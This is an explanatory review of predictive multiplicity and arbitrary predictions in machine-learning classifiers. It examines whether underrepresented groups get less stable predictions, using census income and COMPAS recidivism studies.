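# Underrepresented groups and arbitrary predictions: how scarce data and missing cultural context make models unstable, and what can be done

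## What makes a prediction arbitrary

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records, that turns facts about a new case into a guess, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a released prisoner will commit another crime, or whether an online comment is abusive. Developers who train the same kind of model twice seldom get the same rule. The two versions can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person opposite answers. Researchers call a prediction arbitrary when it depends on a choice that nobody had a reason to make one way or the other. Several have asked whether underrepresented groups (those with few examples in the training data) receive more than their share of arbitrary predictions. Their answers conflict, partly because they measure arbitrariness in different ways and mean different things by "too little data".

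*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arbitrariness with 100 models trained to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. The researchers used COMPAS, a public dataset of American defendants that shares its name with a risk-scoring tool. All 100 models used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. They differed only in their training data, because each learned from its own random resample of the same records. The researchers then ran every model on two defendants whose records they had held back. All 100 predicted that the first defendant would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second, so a court that picked one model at random would be equally likely to get either prediction for that person.

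### Where the chance comes in

Training data are the past cases, with recorded outcomes, that determine a model's weights. A developer usually has one such dataset but could easily have had a slightly different one, such as one that included another year's cases. Cooper and colleagues simulate this variation with the bootstrap, which draws records at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is the same size. Some records then appear more than once, and in a large dataset about 37% of the original records do not appear at all.

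Chance also enters during training. A neural network starts from random weights and adjusts them while it works through the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, and there is no reason to prefer one seed to another. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, retrained toxicity filters in which the seed set the starting weights of the classifying part of the network and the order of the training texts. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each. They found that changing the starting weights often produced more disagreement than changing the order of examples.

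Most of these models output a score between 0 and 1, and the developer sets a cut-off, often 0.5, at which the score becomes a "yes". With a cut-off of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the decision, while a larger change from 0.80 to 0.90 does not affect it. The choice of cut-off reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. In Cooper and colleagues' framework, the cut-off falls to 0.25 if missing a true case is three times as bad as a false alarm. Moving the cut-off also changes whose scores are close to it, and so whose predictions are likely to flip.

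Competing models are models whose overall performance is so close that a developer has no clear reason to prefer any of them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) uses the term predictive multiplicity for when competing models give conflicting predictions for the same case. Its toy example has 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each, with 25 people in every combination. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one "yes". A linear model can only add up weights, so it cannot express that rule and can get at most three of the four combinations right. There are four ways to do this, each 75% accurate and wrong about a different 25 people. More testing will not show that one of these models is better, yet for every one of the 100 people, one model contradicts the other three.

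There is no standard for how close a model's error rate must be to the baseline's. Marx and colleagues add a fixed tolerance to the baseline's error rate, while Gomez and colleagues multiply that rate by one plus the tolerance. If the baseline errs on 20% of cases, a tolerance of 0.01 admits models with up to 21% error under the first rule and 20.2% under the second. Gomez and colleagues derived a tolerance of 0.016 from a statistical confidence interval and kept 35 of their 40 retrained filters. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the tolerance as a choice that depends on the application, which is reasonable but makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

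In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models may fit one dataset about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime, and the collection of competing models is usually called the "Rashomon set". Breiman was worried that these models could imply different causes, leaving it unclear which explanation to believe. Marx and colleagues focused instead on the people who receive the predictions, and proposed ways to count those affected. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi found 80 papers focused on the subject for their survey *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). They sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, with the random seed as the clearest example of an arbitrary choice.

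### Counting disagreement

Two of the common measures count cases. Ambiguity, from Marx and colleagues, starts from a baseline model, usually the one a developer would deploy:

ambiguity = (cases in which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline) ÷ (all cases)

Gomez and colleagues drop the baseline. Their measure, which they call "arbitrariness", is the arbitrariness rate:

arbitrariness rate = (cases on which any two competing models disagree) ÷ (all cases)

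If the baseline is one of the models being compared, the two figures are identical, because when two models disagree, at least one of them must contradict the baseline. The figures can differ when the baseline is not one of those models. Gomez and colleagues, for example, used a downloaded filter as their reference, so their retrained models might all agree with one another and still contradict it. Apicella and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean disagreement between any two models, so the term alone does not show which quantity a study reports.

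Marx and colleagues also define discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer swapped the baseline for a single competitor. Discrepancy cannot exceed the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. In the toy example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%, the highest value this limit allows.

The remaining two measures take account of how lopsided a disagreement is. Suppose M competing models look at one case and k of them predict "yes". Then

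pairwise disagreement for the case = 2k(M − k) ÷ [M(M − 1)]

This is the share of pairs of models that disagree, and a study averages it over cases. Self-consistency, from Cooper and colleagues, is the probability that two models trained by the same process on different samples agree about the case. With B models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ [B(B − 1)]

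When computed over the same models, self-consistency is one minus pairwise disagreement. The two papers differ in which models they include. Gomez and colleagues vary the seed and discard models that fall outside the tolerance. Cooper and colleagues vary the training sample and keep every model, because they want to know how the training process behaves in both good and bad runs.

| How the models split on one case | Counts towards the arbitrariness rate? | Pairwise disagreement | Self-consistency |
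|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | No | 0% | 1.00 |
| 99 to 1 | Yes | 2% | 0.98 |
| 90 to 10 | Yes | 18% | 0.82 |
| 50 to 50 | Yes | 51% | 0.49 |
| 34 to 1 (35 models) | Yes | 6% | 0.94 |

The lowest possible self-consistency is about 0.5, because with only two possible answers, even two coin flips match half the time. (The table has 0.49 because no model is paired with itself.) A self-consistency of 0.6 is therefore close to the worst possible.

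The last row matters for reading studies of toxicity filters. The arbitrariness rate counts a comment on which one of 35 models dissents the same as one with a near-even split, though a single dissenter means that only 34 of the 595 pairs disagree. The rate also rises as researchers train more models. If each model independently had a 2% chance of flipping on every case, there would be some dissent on about 28% of cases with 16 models and about 51% with 35, while expected pairwise disagreement would stay just under 4% in both. An arbitrariness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of models.

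*An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* (Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2023) notes an extreme case: models with 99% accuracy can produce 100% ambiguity. This happens with 100 models if each makes its 1% of errors on different cases. Every case then has one model that disagrees with the others, even though any two models agree on 98% of cases.

Accuracy limits how much models can disagree on average, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) derives that limit. If r of K models get a case wrong, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about it. For a given average error rate, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across cases. With 100 models and an average error rate of 10%, this happens when exactly ten models are wrong on each case, so average self-consistency cannot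 fall below 0.82. Marx and colleagues' four linear models have an average self-consistency of 0.5, the lowest possible at their error rate.

Real models can disagree much less than in the worst case, because they tend to fail on the same people. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models for RisCanvi, a risk-assessment system in Catalan prisons. Although the models weighted the facts about a prisoner quite differently, two picked at random agreed about a random prisoner 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners. The conflicts were concentrated near the cut-off. The same result could be reported as 9% pairwise disagreement or as an arbitrariness rate of about 30%. The existence of many good models is apparently not enough to show that predictions depend heavily on which one is chosen.

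To compare two groups, Cooper and colleagues plot the share of people in each group at or below every level of self-consistency, then measure the area between the two curves (the Wasserstein-1 distance). The area is zero if the curves coincide, and would be 0.5 if every prediction were perfectly stable in one group and a coin flip in the other. They call such a gap systematic arbitrariness, though "unequal arbitrariness" is a plainer name.

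### Unstable, wrong, biased, badly calibrated

None of these formulas includes the true outcome. If all 100 models reject a loan applicant who would have repaid, self-consistency is a perfect 1 even though every model is wrong. When the models split evenly on the defendant, half of them are right, but the split doesn't show which half. Error and instability do tend to occur together, and Khan and colleagues found that models were less stable on the cases they got wrong. But a group could still have a high rate of one and a low rate of the other.

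Steady bias is the most important way a prediction can be wrong without being arbitrary. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily and record offences there that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Any model trained on arrests will tend to overrate the risk posed by people who live in that neighbourhood. Retraining with another random seed will not help, because the distortion is in the labels, the recorded outcomes that the model learns to reproduce.

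Statisticians use "bias" in a narrower sense. They divide expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is randomness in the outcomes that no fixed rule can capture. Bias comes from the chosen family of models, whatever the sample, and variance comes from the particular sample. Cooper and colleagues derive self-consistency from variance. This division does not always cleanly separate the causes of conflict between competing models. In the toy example, the conflict starts with the family of models, and a model that could express "exactly one yes" would end it.

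A model is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 go on to reoffend. Two calibrated models can still give the same person different scores. Suppose one uses only age and the other only criminal record. A young person with no record might score 0.7 on the first, because about 70% of people that age reoffend, and 0.3 on the second, because about 30% of people without a record do. Checking each model's calibration separately would not reveal this disagreement.

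### Uncertainty that more examples would reduce

Two predictions can be equally unstable for different reasons. Khan and colleagues imagine three loan applicants, three equally accurate models and a cut-off of 0.5.

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
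| C | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

B and C each get two approvals and one refusal, so they have the same ambiguity, arbitrariness rate, pairwise disagreement and self-consistency. But the models' scores for B vary widely, while their scores for C are all close to 0.5. The last two columns apply the measures that Khan and colleagues use to distinguish such cases. The spread of scores across models represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true pattern in the population. Entropy, which is 1 for a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 for a score of 0 or 1, represents aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even when the pattern is known.

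In practice, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty differ in how they respond to more data. When Khan and colleagues trained income-prediction models on between 2,000 and 90,000 records, epistemic uncertainty kept falling as the training set grew, while aleatoric uncertainty levelled off at about 50,000 records.

Aleatoric uncertainty can sometimes be reduced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, stress that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty is an absolute notion. Applicant C may be a toss-up given only income and age, but an easy case once the lender also knows about five years of punctual rent. Recording more features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more examples. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) states the general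 rule that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, and that anyone who uses the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" should specify which resource they mean.

### Three shortages

Saying that a group "lacks data" can mean that a dataset includes few of its members, that it records little about each of them, or that the recorded facts are not well understood. Ganesh and colleagues mention both scarce historical records and missing cultural context as sources of arbitrariness for underrepresented groups. Scarce records can involve either of the first two problems, and missing context is the third.

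Predictions for a small group can be arbitrary because they can depend on which few members are in the training data. In a dataset of 10,000 people, a group of 5,000 will typically grow or shrink by about 50 records, or 1%, in a bootstrap resample. A group of 50 will typically grow or shrink by about seven, or 14%, and around 18 of its members will be left out altogether. Whatever a model learns specifically about that group depends on the few who remain, so the group's scores should vary more from one training run to the next. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the group would reduce. If the small group follows the same pattern as the large one, however, the model can learn that pattern from the large group's records, and the small group's size need not matter.

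A thin record has too few facts about one person, and it can affect members of a group even when the data includes millions of them. For example, an applicant's entire credit history might be one card, six months old. Thousands of others have the same file, and some repay while others do not. The best available score is roughly the average repayment rate for such files, and adding 10,000 equally short ones would only make the estimate of that average more precise. Whether the prediction is also unstable depends on the cut-off. If the average is 0.52 and the cut-off is 0.5, retraining could easily flip the decision. At an average of 0.7, the model would consistently approve these applicants, although three in ten would not repay. The obvious remedy is to record more about each person, but a model with more features needs more people to learn from, and a small group may not have them.

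The hardest gap to see in a dataset is missing knowledge of what words mean to the people who use them. Gomez and colleagues point out that language which is discriminatory in the wider society can be part of a community's own dialect and give no offence there. If outsiders label the training texts and always mark such words as toxic, models will learn the mistake, and their predictions will be wrong but very stable. If the labellers disagree, scores will move towards the middle, where the random seed can determine the prediction. In either case, more labels from the same people would not supply the missing knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which some uncertainty comes from a real lack of knowledge, yet no amount of data from the usual source can remove it, while a single example from a different source can.

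## Income prediction from census data and the effect of small group size

Suppose a lender sorts past borrowers into groups, calculates the share of each group that defaulted, and refuses every applicant from a group whose rate is above 25%. One group has a true default rate of 20%, so its members should be approved. If the lender has records on only 100 of them, the rate in those records will exceed 25% about one time in eleven, by chance. With 10,000 records, this will almost never happen. Even with only 100 records, a group with a true rate of 5% is extremely unlikely to have the 26 defaults that would lead the lender to refuse its members.

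| True default rate | Chance that 100 records put it above 25% | Chance that 10,000 records do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | practically none | practically none |
| 20% | 9% | practically none |
| 24% | 36% | 1% |

Two lenders with separate samples of 100 would disagree about the 20% group 16% of the time, a self-consistency of 0.84. For the 24% group, self-consistency falls to 0.54, close to a coin flip. Group size and distance from the cut-off both matter, but distance can matter more. The lender wrongly refuses the 24% group more often with 10,000 records than it refuses the 5% group with 100. Real groups usually differ in both size and distance, so a simple comparison between a small group and a large one cannot separate the two effects.

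The typical error in an estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of records. For a group with a rate of 20%, the error is 4 percentage points with 100 records and 0.4 with 10,000, so a hundred times the data makes the estimate only ten times as precise. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies the same rule to group averages in tests of hate-speech classifiers.

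Most predictive models do not estimate each group's rate separately, so a prediction for a member of a small group may rest mostly on records from people outside it. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes expressing this for medical predictions as the number of identical patients one would have to average to get an equally uncertain estimate. If a model estimates a patient's risk at 20%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, the effective sample size is 400, even if the training data include only 100 people from that patient's group.

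The calculation assumes that the model is correct. If the small group follows a different pattern from the majority, the borrowed records pull its predictions towards the majority's pattern each time the model is retrained, so predictions that were unstable can become consistently wrong.

Medical statisticians have rules for how many patients a model needs, but a sample that is large enough on average can still be too small to give individuals stable predictions. In an example from *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), 300 patients meet a common target for average calibration, yet calibration varies widely between samples of that size. The researchers warn that the resulting instability in predicted risks could change treatment decisions made at a fixed threshold.

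### An artificial minority

Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, tested how a group's share of the data affects ambiguity. They generated an artificial majority and minority whose features followed different statistical patterns, so that a logistic regression could fit one group well only by fitting the other worse. They then varied the ratio of majority to minority. At 10 to 1, ambiguity was much higher in the minority.

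They count a case as ambiguous if some competing model moves its risk estimate by at least 20 percentage points, whether or not the yes-or-no decision changes. To search for competing models deliberately, they take each person in turn, fit the best model that gives that person a particular score, and keep it if its overall performance stays within the tolerance. The result shows how far predictions could move without a noticeable loss of performance, which may be much further than they move when a developer changes the random seed.

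The minority's small share of the data may explain why it fares worse. At 10 to 1, it makes up one eleventh of the data. If a developer tolerates one extra percentage point of overall error, the minority's error rate can rise by 11 points before the model drops out of the competing set, while the majority's can rise by only 1.1. Models that make very different predictions for the minority can therefore have similar overall error rates.

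This mechanism is separate from sampling error. Collecting a thousand times as many records at the same 10-to-1 ratio would nearly eliminate sampling error, but the minority would still be one eleventh of the total, so a model could do just as badly on it and stay within the tolerance. A developer could prevent this by checking performance in each group separately. The effect also depends on different rules fitting the two groups. If one rule fits both, a model that does badly on the minority will usually do badly on the majority too.

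When the same researchers increased the overlap between positive and negative cases in artificial data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21%. They also tested unusual cases, which were prone to ambiguity if they lay near the boundary between the two predictions, but much less so if they lay far from it. So being unlike everyone else in the data does not by itself make a person's prediction unstable.

### Data order and high-earning women

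When researchers retrain a neural network, its overall performance often barely changes while the gap between its error rates for men and women changes a great deal. A method that seems to reduce unfairness may therefore only appear to work because of chance differences between training runs. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) set out to find which source of randomness was responsible and why it affected fairness so much more than accuracy.

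Their main task used 2018 census survey records for 195,665 people in California. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from ten facts, including age, education, occupation, hours worked and sex. It trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers measured fairness by "average odds", which here averages two gaps between men and women: the gap in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies, and the gap in the share of low earners it wrongly labels as high earners.

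The researchers trained the network 50 times changing both the starting weights and the order of the records, 50 times changing only the starting weights, and 50 times changing only the order. Every run used the same training set and the same test set. Changing the order alone produced about as much variation in the fairness gap as changing both, while changing the starting weights alone produced far less.

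When two training runs processed the records in the same order but started from different weights, their fairness gaps rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of .94. The correlation was .04 when the runs started from the same weights but processed the records in different orders. The pattern held for predicting employment from census data (.89 and .01) and for detecting smiles in celebrity photographs (.92 and .01).

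This need not conflict with Apicella and colleagues' finding that starting weights often matter more. They counted individual cases on which models disagreed, whereas average odds measures a gap between groups. If one woman's prediction changes from right to wrong and a similar woman's changes from wrong to right, both predictions change but the gap stays the same.

Data order has such a strong effect because a network learns from small batches of records, here 128 at a time, and adjusts its weights after each one. Even after overall accuracy has levelled off, each batch still shifts the weights slightly to fit the people in it. Suppose a combination of sex and income makes up 10% of the data. A batch will contain about 13 such people on average, but the number will typically be off by three or four, or about a quarter. For a combination that makes up 40%, the typical deviation is only about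 a tenth. The rarer combination's effect on the weights therefore varies more from batch to batch, and the effects of the most recent batches have had the least time to be offset by later ones.

Ganesh and colleagues confirmed that the most recent training batches affect the fairness gap most. They took 1,000 saved versions of the network from different runs and epochs, with widely varying fairness gaps, and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The gaps converged within one epoch (1,070 batches), regardless of each network's earlier training. Extending one run to 3,000 epochs, however, did not stabilize its gap.

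They could also widen or narrow the gap by reordering the same records for one final epoch. Putting equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women in the last batches reduced the gap about as well as established methods for making models fairer, with little effect on overall performance. Using three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened it. The order of training records, which most developers leave to a random number generator, can therefore determine how well a model works for women.

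The researchers divided people by sex and income and counted those in each group whose prediction flipped at least once after epoch 100. The share was almost twice as high among high-earning women, the smallest group, as in any other group. Two standard estimates of a network's uncertainty ranked the four groups in the same order, with predictions for high-earning women the most uncertain.

This count comes from one network during training, not from a comparison of separately trained networks. The researchers show that the fairness gap varies across the epochs of one run much as it does across 200 runs, and they recommend using one run in place of many to save computation. This is good evidence about the gap between groups but weaker evidence about individuals. A person whose prediction changes repeatedly during training is probably near the cut-off and so likely to get different predictions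 from different runs, but the researchers did not test this.

The larger difficulty is that the rare group here is women with high incomes, not women in general. Because this group is defined partly by income, the outcome being predicted, nobody could identify its members when making a prediction. High-earning women may also be hard to classify because their records resemble those of many women who earn less. Their scores would then be near the cut-off even if the data contained many more of them.

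A second experiment, in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024), compares groups defined by race rather than by the outcome being predicted. The researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks, differing only in random seed, to predict people's perceived gender from UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 photographs of faces. People in the Asian group, which the researchers describe as underrepresented, were twice as likely to have low self-consistency as people in any other racial group.

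This is more direct evidence than the count of flips, since it compares finished models and groups people by race alone. But the researchers did not change the number of Asian faces in the data, so the difference could also come from the photographs or from how annotators labelled them. When they adjusted cut-offs to equalise accuracy across racial groups, predictions became less consistent for every group. Equalising accuracy therefore does not guarantee equal stability and can make predictions less stable.

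### Older census data, where men's predictions were less stable

In Adult, an older census dataset that researchers have used for decades to test income prediction, men outnumber women by more than two to one across the six combinations of race and sex listed in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). The counts include 18,038 white men and 7,895 white women. If small groups always received more arbitrary predictions, women in this dataset should receive more arbitrary predictions than men.

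Cooper and colleagues found that men received more arbitrary predictions than women, even though men were the larger group. They trained 101 random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) on resampled versions of the data, and repeated this for ten different splits into training and test sets. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' self-consistency curves was 0.127, about a quarter of the largest possible value. Men also received more arbitrary predictions from single decision trees and logistic regression, although logistic regression was so stable that it gave few men or women arbitrary predictions.

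One possible explanation is that most women in the data are easy to classify as low earners, while the few high earners are not. Cooper and colleagues do not test this, but their published figures make a test possible. They report false positives and false negatives as shares of everyone of that sex. Subtracting the false positives from the predicted high earners and adding the false negatives therefore gives the share who really were high earners. Doing this once for everyone, and again for only those whose self-consistency was at least 0.75, shows how many high and low earners had less stable predictions. (Below 0.75, at least 15 of the 101 models contradict the rest.)

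The table applies this calculation to decision trees, which classify each person through a series of yes-or-no questions, because the figures are available for both the older data and the newer California data. The last two columns are estimated from rounded numbers and could be off by two or three points.

| Data and sex | Share who are high earners | Unstable, everyone | Unstable, high earners | Unstable, low earners |
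|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 11% | 18% | 52% | 14% |
| Adult, men | 32% | 38% | 49% | 32% |
| California 2018, women | 35% | 49% | 61% | 43% |
| California 2018, men | 47% | 51% | 58% | 46% |

The figures for Adult largely support the explanation. Nearly nine in ten women in the dataset are low earners, and only 14% of them had unstable predictions, compared with about half of high-earning women. Random forests show the same pattern at lower rates. About 41% of high earners of either sex had unstable predictions, compared with 7% of low-earning women and 23% of low-earning men.

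But the smaller share of high earners among women explains less than half of the difference between the sexes. If women had the same mix of high and low earners as men, and predictions for each income group of women stayed as stable as before, the share of women with unstable predictions would rise from 18% to about 26%, still below the men's 38%. The rest of the difference arises because low-earning women are easier to classify than low-earning men. Their scores were most likely further below the cut-off, since the random forests predicted a high income for only 10% of women, compared with 30% of men.

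The number of people in each combination of sex and income explains little of the instability. Adult contains roughly six times as many high-earning men as high-earning women, yet predictions for the two groups were about equally unstable. Predictions for low-earning women were far more stable than those for low-earning men, even though the women were a much smaller group. If sampling error were the main cause, predictions for the rarest combination should have been the least stable, as they were in the California experiment of Ganesh and colleagues.

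Cooper and colleagues also analysed the California records, where the difference between the sexes nearly disappeared. With decision trees, 49% of women and 51% of men had unstable predictions, as did 49% of non-white people and 51% of white people. With logistic regression, only about 1% of either sex had unstable predictions.

A change in what the cut-off means probably explains much of this. The task in both datasets is to predict who earns about $50,000 or more, but the Adult data describe the United States in 1994, when that was a high income. Few women in the data earned that much, so predicting "no" was usually correct for them. By 2018, more than a third of the women in the California data earned over $50,000, and it had become hard to predict whether someone of either sex passed the cut-off. Predictions for a group can therefore become much less stable even if its size stays the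 same.

High-earning women were the least stable of the four combinations in the California data, as they were in the neural-network experiment, but the gap was only 61% to 58%. The California data do not show the near-doubling that Ganesh and colleagues reported. The studies used different kinds of model, varied different things and counted instability differently, so either result could be right for its own setting. The larger figure does not establish a general penalty for belonging to a small group.

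### Separating size, label balance and distance from the cut-off

The Adult results suggest that label balance, the proportion of positive and negative outcomes, can matter more than group size. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they divided people by outcome alone. In datasets with few positive cases, including Adult, ambiguity was often concentrated in those cases. In datasets with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, including one on breast-cancer screening, both had the same level of ambiguity.

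The effects of label balance and distance from the cut-off are hard to separate, because a model trained on few positive cases seldom gives anyone a very high score. The positive cases it detects often score just above 0.5. In the screening data, every person with a baseline risk between 45% and 55% was ambiguous under one of the tolerances that Watson-Daniels and colleagues tried. Across all their datasets, fewer than 10% of people whose records had more than 20 exact duplicates were ambiguous. So the number of similar people in the data seems to matter, but "similar" here means having the same recorded facts, which is much narrower than belonging to the same sex or race. Singh and Castillo also argue that it matters where disagreement falls relative to the cut-off, as well as how much there is.

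Models that predict a quantity instead of a yes or no don't need a cut-off. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026), the researchers trained such models with ten random seeds each and sorted the cases into bins by the quantity's true value. The average error in a bin varied more from seed to seed where examples were sparse. Methods designed to improve predictions for rare values did not remove the effect, even when they reduced the average error. Scarcity can evidently cause instability without a cut-off. Some of the variation may come from the measurement, however, because an average over a few test cases fluctuates more than an average over many. The bins also group cases by outcome, so the sparse bins represent rare values rather than small populations.

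*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that a group's size predicts how much it would gain from more data. The paper varied each group's share of the training data, measured the effect on that group's performance, and checked whether the effect was related to the group's original share of the data or to its label balance. Among 10 groups in a collection of skin-lesion images, neither was clearly related to the effect (correlations of −0.10 and 0.03). Among 12 groups in a set of online comments, label balance was very strongly related to it (−0.95), and the correlation with group share was 0.59, just short of conventional statistical significance. The paper proposes looking instead at how clearly a model's internal representation separates the groups. This fits the artificial-minority experiment, in which the groups followed different patterns. However, the paper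 measured performance, which can stay the same for a group while individual predictions flip.

A simulation can separate the effect of sample size from that of risk because the researchers set each person's true risk. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), researchers retrained five types of model 100 times on either 500 or 5,000 simulated patients and plotted the spread of each test patient's predictions against that patient's true risk. They did this once with a new sample for every run and once changing only the random seed, which separates variation caused by the sample from variation caused by randomness in training.

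That simulation varies the size of the whole training set. To isolate the effect of group size, researchers would have to vary the number of records from one group while keeping its proportion of positive outcomes and all other records the same. They could then compare predictions for people with the same true risk when their group is small and when it is large. If predictions were still less stable when the group was small, neither label balance nor distance from the cut-off could explain the difference.

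## Rearrest scores and the studies that disagree about them

American courts use risk scores to help decide which defendants can go free. *Machine Bias*, by the news organisation ProPublica, describes their use at every stage of a case, from setting bond onward. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, calculates such scores from a defendant's answers to a survey. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was 45% more likely to predict a future crime for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar histories, and 77% more likely to rate them a higher risk for violent crime. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

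That argument is about steady bias, but ProPublica also released the records behind its story, and researchers have since used them to study arbitrary predictions. They train new models on the records, so their results don't describe Northpointe's own score. They disagree about which racial group receives the most arbitrary predictions, and about whether any group receives more than the others.

### Who is in the Florida data

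The records come from Broward County, Florida. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), they cover 11,757 people whom COMPAS scored before trial in 2013 and 2014, including 7,214 with two years of follow-up. Many researchers use a filtered file of 6,172 people. Of these, 3,175 are African-American (51%), 2,103 are white (34%), 509 are Hispanic (8%), and the remaining 385 are Asian, Native American or "other" (6%).

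African-American defendants are therefore the largest group. *D-BIAS* (2022) notes that they are 60% of the Black and white defendants in the data, compared with 17% of Florida's population. If predictions about them are unusually unstable, the reason cannot be that the data include too few of them.

Studies often leave out the groups that really are small. *Exploring Equality* (2025) excludes everyone who is neither African-American nor white, because the other groups have too few members. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) points out that studies often reduce race to two categories. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), a law article on a pretrial risk tool, focuses on Hispanic defendants because they had received so little attention.

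*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the file's two-year records include too many people with a new arrest, which affects every result based on the file. The error brings the average risk closer to 50%, where predictions flip most easily, so models trained on a correct sample might be more stable.

### Violent rearrest and the search for a dissenting model

Marx and colleagues looked for conflicting predictions among linear classifiers with 18 features, such as age band, sex, earlier offences and type of charge. They used the most accurate classifier as a baseline. Then, for each defendant, they used an optimisation program to find the most accurate classifier that gave the opposite prediction to the baseline's. If its error rate was within one percentage point of the baseline's, that defendant counted towards ambiguity.

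One of their examples, from predicting rearrest for any crime, shows how closely such a model can be tailored to one person. The baseline predicted that one defendant would be rearrested. The program found another model that predicted the opposite, had the same error rates (32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing), and made the same prediction as the baseline for almost everyone else.

When the models predicted rearrest for a violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% among African-American defendants and 37.2% among white defendants. So for nearly three in four African-American defendants, an almost equally accurate model gives a different prediction from the one in use. Marx and colleagues think that defendants whose predictions conflict in this way should be able to contest them. But ambiguity doesn't measure how often ordinary retraining would change a prediction, because a developer might never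 come across the conflicting model.

The smallest groups may even have had the least ambiguity. Across the eight datasets Marx and colleagues tested, overall ambiguity never exceeded 53%. If the violent-crime data had the racial mix given above, African-American and white defendants would account for about 50 percentage points of the total, and average ambiguity among everyone else probably wasn't much above 20%. This is a rough inference, since the paper doesn't report results for these groups.

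Few people in the file had a violent rearrest. Marx and colleagues copied those people's records until both outcomes were equally common, so they list 8,768 examples, more than the number of people in the file. Judging by the class ratio that Watson-Daniels and colleagues give for the same task, only about 570 people had a violent rearrest, and each appeared about eight times.

The copying also changes who is close to the cut-off. Suppose one in nine people with a certain record was rearrested for a violent crime, which is about the average rate. After copying, that one person counts as much as the other eight together. Predicting "yes" for everyone with that record then produces as many errors as predicting "no", so a competing model can change the prediction for all of them without losing accuracy.

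This may help to explain the gap between the groups. None of the models that Marx and colleagues print uses race, so the gap probably comes from differences in the facts the models do use, possibly including age. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) found that African-American defendants in the Broward data were younger on average, and that the probability of a new charge fell with age. Marx and colleagues did not test this explanation, but youth could raise many African-American defendants' scores from well below the cut-off to near it, while older white defendants' scores stayed well below.

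### Risk estimates that can move by 20 points

Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a different order among the groups when they predicted the risk of rearrest for any crime. Ambiguity, again the share of people whose estimated risk changed by at least 20 percentage points, was 39% among African-American defendants, 49% among white defendants and 98% among Hispanic defendants.

Overall ambiguity was 51.4%, which is possible with the filtered file's racial mix only if nearly all of the Asian, Native American and "other" defendants had ambiguous predictions too. Ambiguity would then rise steadily as groups got smaller, as it did in the researchers' experiment with an artificial minority.

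The definition of a competing model could produce this pattern. A model qualified if its average log loss was no more than 0.01 above the baseline's 0.612. Log loss is a penalty that grows as a model assigns more probability to the wrong outcome. If a person's true risk is 40%, an estimate of 60% adds about 0.08 to the expected loss for that person. A model could therefore make errors of this size for about 12% of defendants and still qualify. That 12% could include every Hispanic defendant, but not every white defendant or every African-American defendant.

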